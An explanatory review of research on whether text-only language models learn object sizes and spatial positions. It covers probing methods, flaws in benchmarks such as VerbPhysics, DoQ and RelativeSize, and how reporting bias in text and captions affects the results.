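# Do text-only language models know how big things are and where they stand? What probing shows and where it misleads

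## The question and the ways of testing it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict words. A text-only model is one whose training data contained no images, audio or video. Researchers have long wondered whether such a model can learn how big things are and where they stand relative to one another, which people learn by looking around.

The test items are very simple. One about size, from *Things not Written in Text* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2022), is the sentence "A sofa is ____ than a mountain". A text-only model gave "larger" a probability of 7.2% and "smaller" 6.6%, with the remaining 86% spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Between those two words, the model favoured the wrong one by about 52 to 48.

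An item about position from the same dataset reads "A man washes the car. He is ____ the car." The choices are above, below, inside and beside, and the right one is "beside". If the man drives the car, the right one is "inside". Liu and colleagues gave every object two actions with different answers, so that a model cannot succeed just by picking the preposition that often occurs with "man" and "car".

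Anyone who can see knows these facts, but people rarely write them down. As Liu and colleagues point out, people write that lions are big but seldom say how big. An encyclopedia article on cycling has no reason to mention that the cyclist is on top of the bicycle. This is one form of reporting bias, the tendency of text to leave out what everyone knows. It makes size and position a harder test than, say, the capitals of countries, because a model may have read the capital of France many times. It has very likely never read a comparison of a suitcase and a tiger, so if it can rank them, it has very likely inferred the answer from indirect evidence.

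Whether text-only models know the sizes and positions of things is disputed, partly because the measurements disagree. RoBERTa-large, a text-only model from 2019, scored 54% on the size items of Liu and colleagues, where guessing would score 50%. The same model scored 84% on the size items that Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) built for *oLMpics*.

### What a text-only model learns from

Text-only models learn by predicting words in one of two ways. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, which Facebook released a year later, are masked models. During training, a program hides some words in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary for each gap. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the hidden words slightly more probable. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but Facebook tuned it more carefully and trained it on ten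 times as much text.

OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's OPT and Llama are next-word models, which predict each word using only the words before it. Nearly all chat models are of this type.

Neither procedure explicitly teaches the model about size, but some predictions improve if the model's numbers reflect it. For example, after "the piano was too wide for the", the word "doorway" should get a higher probability than "valley". Any information a text-only model has about size or position is there because it helped with predictions like this one.

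The difference between the two types matters for testing. A masked model sees both sides of the blank, so a researcher can hide one word, as with the sofa, and compare the candidates. A next-word model that has got as far as "A sofa is" has not yet met the mountain. Researchers therefore often compare the probabilities of two complete sentences, one with "larger" and one with "smaller". The ratio of those probabilities is a product r₁ × r₂, where

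- r₁ = P("larger" after "A sofa is") ÷ P("smaller" after "A sofa is")
- r₂ = P("than a mountain" after "A sofa is larger") ÷ P("than a mountain" after "A sofa is smaller")

Only r₂ depends on the mountain. If r₁ is lopsided enough, because "larger" is the more common word in such sentences, the verdict will be the same whether the other object is a mountain or a thimble. A wrong verdict may then have little to do with what the model knows about the size of sofas.

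*Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026), a paper on using language models to predict where objects are likely to be, describes a related difficulty. The probability of a string depends on its form as well as its meaning, and strings that express the same answer split the probability between them. "Bigger" takes probability away from "larger", although both give the same answer about the sofa.

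### What "the model knows" can mean

Someone who says a model knows that a sofa is smaller than a mountain may mean that it gives the right answer. They may also mean that it gives the right answer however the question is worded, which is more demanding, or that the fact is represented somewhere inside the model, even if its answers don't reflect it.

Accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, is the easiest result to measure, and most studies report it. A single right answer is very weak evidence that a model knows something, since a random guess would often be right too.

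Researchers test whether a model's answers are consistent by rewording or rearranging the question. Liu and colleagues found that changing "larger" to "bigger" among the permitted answers can change BERT's predictions a lot. Other checks swap the two objects (symmetry) or test whether the answers for three objects fit together (transitivity). An experiment on ages by Talmor and colleagues shows how inconsistent a model with high accuracy can be. RoBERTa-large chose correctly between "younger" and "older" 98% of the time when the sentence gave two people's ages, but 76% of the time when a reworded sentence gave their years of birth. When the researchers kept the birth-year sentence but put in small numbers that usually stand for ages, accuracy fell to 12%, far below chance. The model was apparently treating the numbers as ages and disregarding the words around them, so the 98% score alone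 would overstate its ability to compare ages.

As a language model reads a sentence, it computes activations, which are lists of numbers for each word. Researchers train a hidden-state probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict the property in question from these activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a linear classifier on activations from sentences of the form "The X is above the Y", using six different relations, and tested it on pairs of objects that were not in its training data. Because each sentence states the relation, success shows only that the activations carry what the model has just read, not that the model knows where objects such as lamps usually stand.

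A model can know sizes and positions in one of these senses but not in another. A model that ranked all objects backwards would be consistent but always wrong. A model that always answered "larger" would be right on half of any dataset that lists each pair in both orders, but would contradict itself on every pair. A model's activations might separate large objects from small ones cleanly even if its answers don't reflect the difference. And a linear classifier can miss a fact that the model stores nonlinearly and uses correctly.

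Talmor and colleagues conclude from this that, in their own tests, success shows that a model has the skill, but failure does not show that it lacks it, since the phrasing may be at fault. The point about failure seems right, but success shows the skill only if nothing simpler could have produced it. They also tried several phrasings for each task and kept the one with the highest average accuracy across the models, which biases the results somewhat towards success.

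Most of the evidence comes from fill-in-the-blank probes like the two that opened this section. Others ask the model a direct question ("Is a sofa larger than a mountain?"), sometimes with a hint that may be true or false. Some ask for a number, such as the length of a lion, and measure how far off the estimate is. Consistency checks compare a model's answers with each other, so they need no answer key. Hidden-state probes examine the model's internal activations instead of its answers. Researchers also give the same items to models trained on both pictures and text. If those models do much better, pictures may be supplying what text leaves out, though the models usually differ in other ways too.

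### Chance level, zero-shot tests and fine-tuning

The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two permitted answers and 25% with four. A score near chance is weak evidence of anything. Someone who answers 500 items by flipping a coin, the number in the size dataset of Liu and colleagues, will score between about 46% and 54% nineteen times out of twenty.

If one answer is right more often than the others, a program can beat random guessing without any knowledge of size by always giving that answer. Talmor and colleagues used statements like "A pig is ____ smaller than a cat" with five permitted words, from "never" to "always". Chance was 20%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 35.5%. Liu and colleagues dealt with this in their size items by including each pair in both orders, so that "larger" and "smaller" are right equally often.

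In a zero-shot test, the model gets no examples of the task and no additional training. This is the cleanest way to test what a model learned from text, but a model that has the knowledge can still fail if the wording is clumsy or unfamiliar.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, avoids the problem of phrasing, but the model may then learn the answers from the examples. To guard against this, Talmor and colleagues kept the activations fixed and trained only the small network that turns them into word probabilities. They used mostly between 62 and 4,000 examples and looked at how fast accuracy rose, since a model that needs only a few examples probably had the knowledge already and was learning the format. They also ran a control with the language stripped out, in which an age item became "24 ____ 55" and the nonsense words "blah" and "ya" replaced "older"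 and "younger". RoBERTa-large reached nearly 100% with the full sentence but stayed at 50% with the stripped one, so its success did depend on what it had learned about language before fine-tuning.

The task with "never" and "always" gave the opposite result. RoBERTa-large scored 14% zero-shot, worse than guessing, and 55% after fine-tuning. But a baseline that used simple word vectors instead of the pre-trained model reached 56%, so the improvement came from the fine-tuning examples rather than from knowledge the model already had. A fine-tuned score for size or position means little without such a baseline for comparison.

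### Which models are text-only

Many studies use BERT and RoBERTa partly because these models are certainly text-only. Both are old, and tiny by current standards. A leading chat model will answer the sofa and mountain question correctly, but many of the leading chat models of 2025 and 2026 also learned from images, so nobody can tell whether their answers came from text or from photographs. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini publish little about the mix of data they train on.

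Open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, are also moving beyond text. TechNode reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is the first in its series to take images and video as well as text. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in autumn 2026, has a component for processing images, according to Gölge (2026) in *Machine Learns*.

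Several capable open models qualify as text-only, or probably do. The strongest case is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including scientific PDFs converted to plain text. They released all the training data, so anyone can check whether it is text-only. They also released copies of the model from intermediate points in training, which would let a researcher see when knowledge of size appears, if it does.

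The gpt-oss models are a pair of open models with about 117 and 21 billion parameters (another word for weights). We have to rely on the developer for what they were trained on, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explicitly describes the pretraining data as a "text-only dataset" of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters in its Pro version. The training material listed in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) consists of more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. The list doesn't mention images, and NVIDIA gives the model's data modality as text.

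Other models are text-only in the weaker sense that they read and write only text. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* describes Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as text-only, citing the company's documentation. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, a software directory entry, notes that Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, reads and writes only text. Neither description establishes that the model was trained only on text, since a developer could train a model partly on images and then release a version that accepts none.

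Even a model that meets the definition has some indirect contact with pictures, because sighted people wrote most of its text, including captions and descriptions of photographs. Newer models also train on text that other models wrote. Ettinger and colleagues report that the later stages of Olmo 3's training include synthetic examples. If an image-trained model wrote some of a text-only model's training data, a little of what it learned from pictures could pass into the text-only model. Researchers can search Olmo 3's training data for such text, but they can't search gpt-oss's because OpenAI has not released it.

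## How the datasets decide the right answer

Researchers decide the right answer to a question, such as whether a mountain is bigger than a sofa, either by asking people or by collecting measurements from web pages. Both methods produce some flawed questions, so a model can lose points on one that makes no sense and gain them on another that takes hardly any knowledge.

### Asking people which thing is bigger

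Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016), in *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*, built a dataset called RelativeSize to test a program that estimated sizes from photographs and search results. They used comparisons because a kind of object has no single size (cars range from minis to SUVs). Annotators saw pairs drawn from 41 physical objects and answered "Which one is bigger?", with "not obvious" as a third option. The annotators agreed on about 90% of the questions. The researchers kept only those pairs, minus the ones judged "not obvious", such as a bird and a microscope.

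The surveys covered about 350 comparisons. The researchers checked that the answers never formed a loop, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, which could happen if people meant length in one comparison and weight in the next. They then added every pair the answers implied, so if people had put A above B and B above C, the dataset also included A above C. The final dataset has 486 pairs, so people had not judged at least a quarter of them directly.

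The 41 objects can form 820 pairs, but the dataset leaves out a large share of them, including those that people found hard. RelativeSize is therefore easy by design, and a model that does badly on it is failing at comparisons most people find obvious. The objects also appear unevenly: "eye" is in 35 pairs and "window" in only 13, presumably because nearly everything is obviously bigger than an eye. A model that had learned only that eyes are tiny would get 7% of the dataset right. Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) checked for shortcuts of this kind in *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*. Classifiers that used a language model's representations of the objects did significantly better than baselines that had only memorized that some objects are larger than any other.

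In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) used verbs to compare the sizes of objects. "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler without mentioning size. The researchers took 100 common action verbs and listed the constructions in which each one appears, which gave 813 templates such as "x threw y". Crowd workers thought of a few plausible objects for x and y, then judged how x and y generally compare in size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed. For example, someone who throws a thing is usually bigger, heavier and slower than it.

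The object pairs in their dataset, VerbPhysics, came from the same templates. Forbes and Choi searched a large collection of parsed text for nouns that occur together in these constructions more often than chance. They replaced some words for people with a generic "human" and dropped nouns that the dictionary database WordNet lists as abstract. Crowd workers compared the 3,656 pairs on the same five properties, judging the first object greater, smaller or about equal, or answering that there was no general relation. For size, at least two of the three workers agreed on 95% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 59%. Forbes and Choi dropped the pairs with no majority or no general relation, which left 2,552 for size. With three answers left, random guessing scores 33%, but always giving the most common answer scores 51%.

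### The trouble with VerbPhysics

In *How Large Are Lions?*, Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) inspected 100 comparisons from VerbPhysics after their own method did poorly on it. They agreed with only 57% of the labels and judged that 47% of the comparisons could not sensibly be made. One item compares a father with clothes by size, another compares a seal with a place, and a third compares a friend with a bed by strength.

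They then had crowd workers trained to spot invalid comparisons relabel 7,322 of the items, and discarded 59.5% of them because the objects were not comparable or the workers could not agree. On the remaining items, the new labels matched the old ones almost perfectly. So Forbes and Choi's workers had labeled the valid comparisons correctly, but they had also chosen a relation for many invalid ones, even though "no general relation" was an option. People comparing two objects apparently tend to pick one unless they have been trained to ask first whether the comparison makes sense.

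A 59.5% discard rate is too large to explain by Elazar and colleagues' interest in the outcome, or by the fact that the 7,322 items were those their own resource could answer. Cleaning the items also raised the best existing method's score from 76% to 87%.

The researchers found another fault that affects only models trained on part of the dataset. In 95.7% of the test items, at least one of the objects had already appeared in the training items, so a model could do well by remembering that houses are big. When the researchers split the data again to prevent this, the best method's score fell from 76% to about 70%. The problem doesn't affect zero-shot tests, but it can affect hidden-state probes because they are trained on labelled objects.

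### Mining measurements from web pages

Elazar and colleagues wanted numbers as well as rankings. Their program used a set of rules to find measurements in billions of English web pages, then converted them to standard units. It linked each measurement to the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same sentence or, in stricter versions, only to those within ten or three words. It skipped sentences that contained a negation such as "not" or "without". The resulting dataset, Distributions over Quantities (DoQ), gives the spread of lengths, masses, speeds and other quantities mentioned near each word. Of two objects, the one with the larger median length is taken to be longer.

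The program does not check whether the measurement describes the noun. It correctly records a length for "tunnels" from a sentence about a railway with 25 km of tunnels. But it also records a length of nine miles for Everest from a mention of seeing the mountain from nine miles away, and a volume of two litres for cars from "cars with engine size below 2 Litres". Random errors should have little effect on the median when there are enough sentences, and more than 350,000 combinations of word and property in DoQ have over 1,000 measurements each.

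Collecting more data does not remove systematic errors. For example, people write about alfalfa by the harvest, so DoQ records its mass in tons, far above that of a watermelon. Human annotators judged alfalfa to be lighter than a watermelon.

To check DoQ, Elazar and colleagues took its median for 1,271 combinations of object and property, widened it to the surrounding order of magnitude, and asked people whether the typical value fell in that range. The people asked said yes for 79% of the lengths and 61% of the masses. On RelativeSize, where the size differences are obvious, DoQ's medians agree with the human labels 88% of the time. On a new human-labelled set that compares things of the same category, such as two animals or two household objects, agreement is about 62%, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. Using DoQ as it stands to grade close comparisons would therefore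 mark many correct answers wrong.

Testing text-only models against DoQ is also circular, because DoQ comes from the same sort of text the models learn from. Suppose a model's training text mentions alfalfa mostly in farm reports, so the model associates it with tons. Its answer that alfalfa is heavier than a watermelon would count as correct under DoQ, while a model that had worked out the weight of a single plant would lose a point. A high score may therefore mean only that the model has learned which numbers people write near which nouns, not how big things are. Circularity can't explain a low score, though. A model that does badly against DoQ has missed information that was in the text, unless DoQ is wrong about the objects in question.

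Researchers who use DoQ know about this circularity. In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) put "ground truth" in quotation marks when describing DoQ, and they checked their results against the human labels of VerbPhysics. Talmor and colleagues used DoQ's medians only to sort the objects in their size test into bands, then corrected the errors by hand. Their answer key therefore reflects their own judgement more than DoQ, so the circularity has little effect on their 84% result.

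VerbPhysics has a milder form of the same problem. People labelled its object pairs, but the pairs came from text, so they include only things that people write about together. This probably favours a text-only model.

### The benchmark of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues chose 25 everyday objects and themselves sorted them into five groups, from smallest to largest, rather than relying on the web or crowd workers. They did the same for height. The grouping follows a 1970s psychology finding that people sort sizes into a few fuzzy classes.

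| Group | Size | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ant, coin, nut, bullet, dice | ant, insect, water drop, bullet, dice |
| 2 | bird, cup, shell, bottle, wallet | bird, cup, shoe, bottle, mobile phone |
| 3 | tyre, chair, microwave, dog, suitcase | table, chair, trash can, sofa, suitcase |
| 4 | human, sofa, bookshelf, tiger, bed | human, horse, bookshelf, camel, door |
| 5 | house, cinema, mountain, truck, plane | apartment, theatre, giraffe, truck, street lamp |

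Each item compares two objects from different groups. The five groups form ten pairs, each giving 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of objects, for a total of 250 object pairs. Each object pair appears in both orders, so there are 500 items for size and another 500 for height. Five annotators checked the comparisons.

Asking each question in both orders prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "larger", but it can still score well without comparing the two objects. A program could use only the first object, answering "larger" if it comes from the top two groups, "smaller" if it comes from the bottom two, and either one if it comes from the middle group. It would be right on all 200 items that begin with something from group 1 or 5, on 150 of the 200 that begin with group 2 or 4, and on half of the remaining 100. That is 400 out of 500, or 80%. The program does have some information about which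 things are big and which are small, but its score would be no evidence that it can rank two objects against each other. The text-only models that Liu and colleagues tested scored far below 80%.

The 224 position items, which five annotators also checked, pair each object with two actions. A model that ignores the action can get at most one of the two right, so it can score at most 50%, however well it knows which preposition goes with "car". Nothing in the design makes the four answers equally common, so a model that always gives the same preposition could score well above the chance level of 25%.

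The design does not stop a model from ignoring the object instead. If "drives" always goes with "inside", the verb alone gives the answer. Ruling this out would take examples where the same verb has different answers for different objects. In one example from *Acquiring Common Sense Spatial Knowledge through Implicit Spatial Templates* (Collell, Van Gool and Moens, 2017), a kite that a man is pulling is above him, but luggage that he is pulling is not.

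Collell and colleagues took their answers from the rectangles that people had drawn around objects in about 108,000 photographs. This gives far more data than 224 handwritten sentences, but photographs are flat, so the rectangles can mislead. Liu and colleagues point out that a man washing a car stands in front of it, so his rectangle lies within the car's, and a rule that compares rectangles will put him inside the car. A person choosing from a list of four prepositions judges such cases better.

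### Choices that move the score

The simplest way to make a size test harder is to choose objects that are closer in size. Talmor and colleagues published RoBERTa-large's answers for eight objects, from a nail to the sun, each compared with all the others in both orders. Nine of the 56 answers are wrong. In four of them the second object is the sun, and in four of the other five the objects are next to each other in the size order, such as a laptop and a table. Liu and colleagues never compare objects within a size group, but 100 of their 250 pairs come from neighbouring groups, so one could build both easier and harder tests from the same 25 objects.

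Some researchers require a minimum difference between the objects being compared. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, reused Liu and colleagues' size and height items and added items about mass, in which the two objects must differ by more than a pound. They justify this minimum by the Weber–Fechner laws, which describe how large a difference people can perceive. But under Weber's law the noticeable difference grows in proportion to the weight, so the minimum should be a ratio. A fixed minimum of one pound rules out comparing their lightest object, a Lego brick of 0.026 pounds, with something of 0.9 pounds, even though that is about 35 times as heavy.

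The word "bigger" is also ambiguous. Bagherinezhad and colleagues did not tell their annotators whether it meant length, height, area or volume, and the answer for a ladder and a refrigerator depends on which is meant. Zhang and colleagues note that the lengths in DoQ can also be widths or heights, so they gave their models the sentence "The X is big" rather than "The X is long". Liu and colleagues' separate set for height removes some of the ambiguity and changes some answers. For example, a sofa is in a higher group than a chair for size, but they are in the same group for height.

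Some words also have two meanings. Zhang and colleagues mention "crane", which is a bird or a machine, and "runner", whose lengths in DoQ form two peaks, one for strips of cloth and one for races. Elazar and colleagues found that the lengths for "bat" combine baseball bats, cricket bats, the animal, and probably the distance that a bat flew. Researchers can fix this by restricting the domain, since among animals a crane is always a bird. Liu and colleagues chose mostly unambiguous words, but a few are still ambiguous. "Shell" is in group 2 and "nut" in group 1, so the key has a shell larger than a nut. That is true of a large seashell and a peanut, or of an artillery shell, but hardly of a walnut and its own shell. "Truck" is above "camel" in the height set, which is right for a lorry but doubtful for a pickup.

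For position, the most important choice is to keep prepositions out of the question, because a model can copy the answer from a sentence such as "a man is sitting on the chair". Liu and colleagues therefore wrote only actions without prepositions. Collell and colleagues had filtered their data in the same way. They removed about 852,000 descriptions that used one of 36 prepositions and kept about 378,000. There is some evidence that the precaution matters. Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa (2023), in *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, found that large language models can infer which of two objects is larger from "in" and "into" in a sentence, but not from the verbs.

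### One sound item and one unsound one

Liu and colleagues' size set includes the item "A cup is ____ than a sofa." The right answer is "smaller", whether one measures length, height, volume or weight. It holds for a teacup, a paper cup or nearly any trophy, and for any ordinary sofa. The set also includes the same pair in reverse, and the comparison is unlikely to appear in a model's training text. If a model gets this item wrong, either the wording caused the error or the model doesn't know how big cups and sofas are.

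Talmor and colleagues illustrate their size test with a sentence comparing an airplane and a house, and they count "larger" as the correct answer for the airplane. An airliner is longer than a house, but a four-seat propeller plane has much less volume than one, so most people could argue for either answer. Two of the researchers scored 100% on the size items, but this shows only that they agreed with their own key. RoBERTa-large answered that a house is larger than an airplane, which counts as one of its nine mistakes. The other test doesn't compare houses with planes, because Liu and colleagues put them in the same group.

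## What text leaves out about size and position

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) define reporting bias as the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. It includes writing often about rare events as well as leaving out the obvious. They measured it by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times, while "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" together appear 1.9 million times, with "breathed" accounting for 725,000. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Phrases like "my head" or "her head" outnumber the same phrases with "gallbladder" by about a thousand to one, though nearly everyone has one of each.

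Gordon and Van Durme trace the gap to two habits. People say as much as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a maxim of conversation, and they prefer to talk about what is interesting. As a result, text leaves out ordinary facts, such as that houses are larger than birds. People also write about unusual cases more than normal ones, so they tend to mention that a pencil is blue but call a yellow one just a pencil.

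A model should score near chance on subjects that its training text leaves out, because it has to guess. If the text mostly describes exceptions, the model should keep giving the same wrong answer and score below chance on the affected items.

Crashes are an extreme case of distortion. The United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and about 101,000 motorcycle crashes, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often. That is about 7,000 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash, though the comparison is rough because the text covers more than one year and one country. Hair colour is a milder case. "Brown hair" appears 595,000 times and "red hair" 383,000 times, which greatly overstates how common red hair is but still puts the two in the right order. A size comparison needs only the order, so it can be correct even when the text distorts the amounts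 a good deal.

Reading more text helps only to a limited extent. Gordon and Van Durme describe an evaluation of Knext, a program that collects general claims from text. Judges found claims more acceptable if the program had extracted them two or more times rather than once, but further repetition made no difference.

### Do language models inherit the bias?

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated these comparisons with language models. They used US statistics to estimate how often various things happen to a person in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. They then compared these estimates with word counts and with the probabilities that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ____". They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart.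 The word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so all three models were further from the estimates than the word counts were. The models were more accurate than the counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare ones such as dying. BERT's top verb for "The person is ____" was "killed".

Some of the models' continuations were dull and others were sensational. Given "The man turned on the faucet", one version of GPT-2 described water gushing out of the sink. Under a different setting, the same model described the man's blood spraying everywhere.

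This is weaker evidence of false beliefs than it looks. Someone who begins a sentence with "The person is" usually has news to report, so "killed" may be a good prediction of the next word. Shwartz and Choi say that the scores are not frequencies, only a common stand-in for plausibility. A better test is to ask about a lasting property and check the answer against a source other than text.

### Colour, where the measurements are best

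In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 basic colours. Of these objects, 198 have one typical colour (carrots), 208 have two to four (apples), and 115 can be almost any colour (cars). The researchers compared the answers with counts from Google's collection of digitised books.

The counts show both omission and distortion. Colour is omitted more often for the one-colour objects, where a colour word comes directly before the noun in only 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20% for the any-colour objects, because people write "red car" but seldom "orange carrot". The colours that are mentioned give a distorted picture. "Green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana", and the colour that books mention most often is the typical one for only 44% of the one-colour objects.

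Text-only models did no better than the counts. On the one-colour objects, RoBERTa chose the right colour 43% of the time, GPT-2 40%, and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, 34%. These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because Paik and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object, but they are still far above the 9% expected from random guessing.

Shwartz and Choi also tested colour, but they took their answers from Wikipedia sentences, so their test is circular in the same way as one based on DoQ. In those sentences, the most common colour for a banana is green, and there are "blue cats". Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, compared Wikipedia with people's descriptions of photographs. For one-colour objects, the most common colour matched human judgements 35.5% of the time in Wikipedia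 and 80% of the time in the descriptions. Wikipedia most often describes penguins as blue because it has an article on a species called the blue penguin.

All the models in these studies were small. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, with up to 540 billion, on Paik's objects. The models completed sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", after seeing zero, one or five solved examples.

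| Source of the answer | All objects, % right | One-colour objects, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from Google Books | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 37.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), no examples | 55.5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), five examples | 63.1 | 82.3 |
| PaLM (540 billion), no examples | 42.6 | 53.0 |
| PaLM (540 billion), five examples | 64.9 | 80.8 |

The large models do best on the one-colour objects, whose colour text most often leaves out. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues found only one clear mistake, red picnic baskets, among ten of PaLM's errors on these objects. The other nine came from ambiguous questions or how the dataset was built. In the tests with five examples, GPT-3's agreement with the human judgements kept rising as the model grew, while its agreement with the book counts levelled off.

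A single solved example raised PaLM's overall score from 42.6% to 63.9%. One example cannot teach a model the colours of 500 objects, so it must have shown PaLM what kind of answer was wanted. Some of what looks like reporting bias in a zero-shot test therefore comes from the model misunderstanding whether the question is about the normal case or the noteworthy one. The smallest GPT-3 gained only three points from one example, so it probably did lack the knowledge.

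Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues point out that a large model may remember longer passages that state an object's colour, which counts of neighbouring words miss. If so, the text contained the answer for about four in five of the objects whose colour people rarely mention, and the models did not infer it. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues had concluded that larger models are no better at this, but the text-only models they compared had only a few hundred million parameters, and the gains appear mainly above ten billion.

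### How much of this applies to size

Omission is at least as much of a problem for size as for colour. A text could give the typical colours of Paik's 521 objects in 521 sentences, but the same objects form 135,460 pairs, and no text compares more than a small fraction of them. *Inferring spatial relations from textual descriptions of images* (2021) notes, citing earlier work, that written comparisons of size are very limited. But sizes lie on one scale, so a reader who has learned the rough size of each object can compare any two, including pairs that nobody has written about.

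Text can also distort size, because "big" and "small", unlike "yellow", usually compare a thing with others of its kind. A small house is much bigger than a big dog. People write "small house" because houses vary in size, and a model that took the phrase at face value would be misled about how houses compare with other things.

There is some evidence that this happens. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues sorted 107 nouns into five size classes, from pills to mountains. They then measured where each noun falls on the line from "small" to "large" in a model's word representations. In BERT, larger things generally lie nearer to "large", but the trend sometimes fails in the largest class. They suggest the cause is nouns such as "pool" and "house", which often follow "small", but they did not count the phrases, so this is a guess. It is the closest parallel for size to the green banana, though much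 milder, since the order goes wrong only at one end.

They also gave models sentences of the form "A table is larger than ____" and measured how well the ranking of candidate nouns matched the true classes. BERT scored 80% with "larger" and 67% with "smaller". These are not ordinary accuracies, and random guessing would not score 50%. Both wordings draw on the same facts, so the difference must come from how BERT treated the two words. Oscar, which has BERT's design but also learned from pictures, scored almost the same, 79.5% and 68%. On colour, Oscar was right twice as often as BERT, 24% against 12%. So either text leaves out less about size than about colour, or this test of size was not sensitive enough to show the difference.

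Size words in captions are also a poor guide to how large an object appears in the picture. *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning* (2019) used photographs of cats, planes, tables, dogs, birds and trucks from COCO, a large collection with human-written captions. It compared the rectangles around objects that captions called "big" with those around objects called "small", and found no relation between the word and the rectangle's size. Tables called "small" had larger rectangles on average. The captions may still be right about the tables, because a rectangle's size depends on how near the camera was.

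### Position, and captions that leave it out

Even picture captions rarely describe where things are, according to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched collections of captions for words such as "above" and "left of", then checked samples by hand to remove false hits such as "right of way". In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, an estimated 0.1% of captions described a position, while 3.2% contained the word "black". In COCO, where paid workers wrote the captions, 3.7% described a position.

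Captions also leave out whole objects. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) compared COCO captions with a separate record of what was in each picture. They found that people mentioned the kind of object they left out most often only about half the times it appeared.

Kamath and colleagues explain why captions rarely mention position much as Gordon and Van Durme explain why text rarely mentions breathing. Someone who photographs two pets writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" makes the arrangement sound important. To test this, they had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Eight of the 100 captions described a position under COCO's original instructions, compared with between 14 and 21 under instructions that asked for positions. People can describe positions but rarely do so unprompted, and most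 captions lacked them even when the instructions asked.

Kamath and colleagues then asked whether more data or bigger models would close the gap. They gave models photographs of two household objects and four captions to choose from, using "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". Guessing scores 25%. Versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, scored between 26% and 31% whatever their size. Tests on 32 versions trained with different amounts of data showed no improvement with scale, and adding captions translated from other languages didn't help.

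The paper's title overstates its results. Several newer image-trained models, including Qwen2-VL with only 7 billion parameters, scored between 92% and 98% on the same test. Kamath and colleagues attribute such scores to better data, which is plausible, but the developers have not published enough about their data for anyone to check.

It is also unclear how far the CLIP result applies to text-only models. To match a caption with a picture, CLIP usually only has to detect a cat and a dog, so it can mostly ignore "left of". A model that predicts the next word can't, because "left" is one of the words it has to predict. More text also contains more rare sentences, so even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million. The colour results suggest that very large text-only models can use facts that text seldom states, but nobody has shown this for position with a comparable experiment.

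### How text gives size away without stating it

Even a short caption can carry information about size. Kamath and colleagues mention a linguistic finding that people describe the smaller and more movable thing in relation to the larger one, so people write "a poster above a bed" and hardly ever "a bed under a poster". A model could learn from this word order alone that posters are smaller than beds.

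Gordon and Van Durme list other constructions that reveal what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do, and "The tree had no branches" implies that most trees have them. Mentions of unusual sizes reveal normal ones in the same way. "A rat the size of a cat" is worth writing only because rats are normally smaller than cats.

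Other evidence is more direct, such as the measurements Elazar and colleagues collected from web pages. Verbs also carry hints, as Forbes and Choi showed with VerbPhysics. *Inferring spatial relations from textual descriptions of images* reports that relative sizes can be learned from relations the text only implies.

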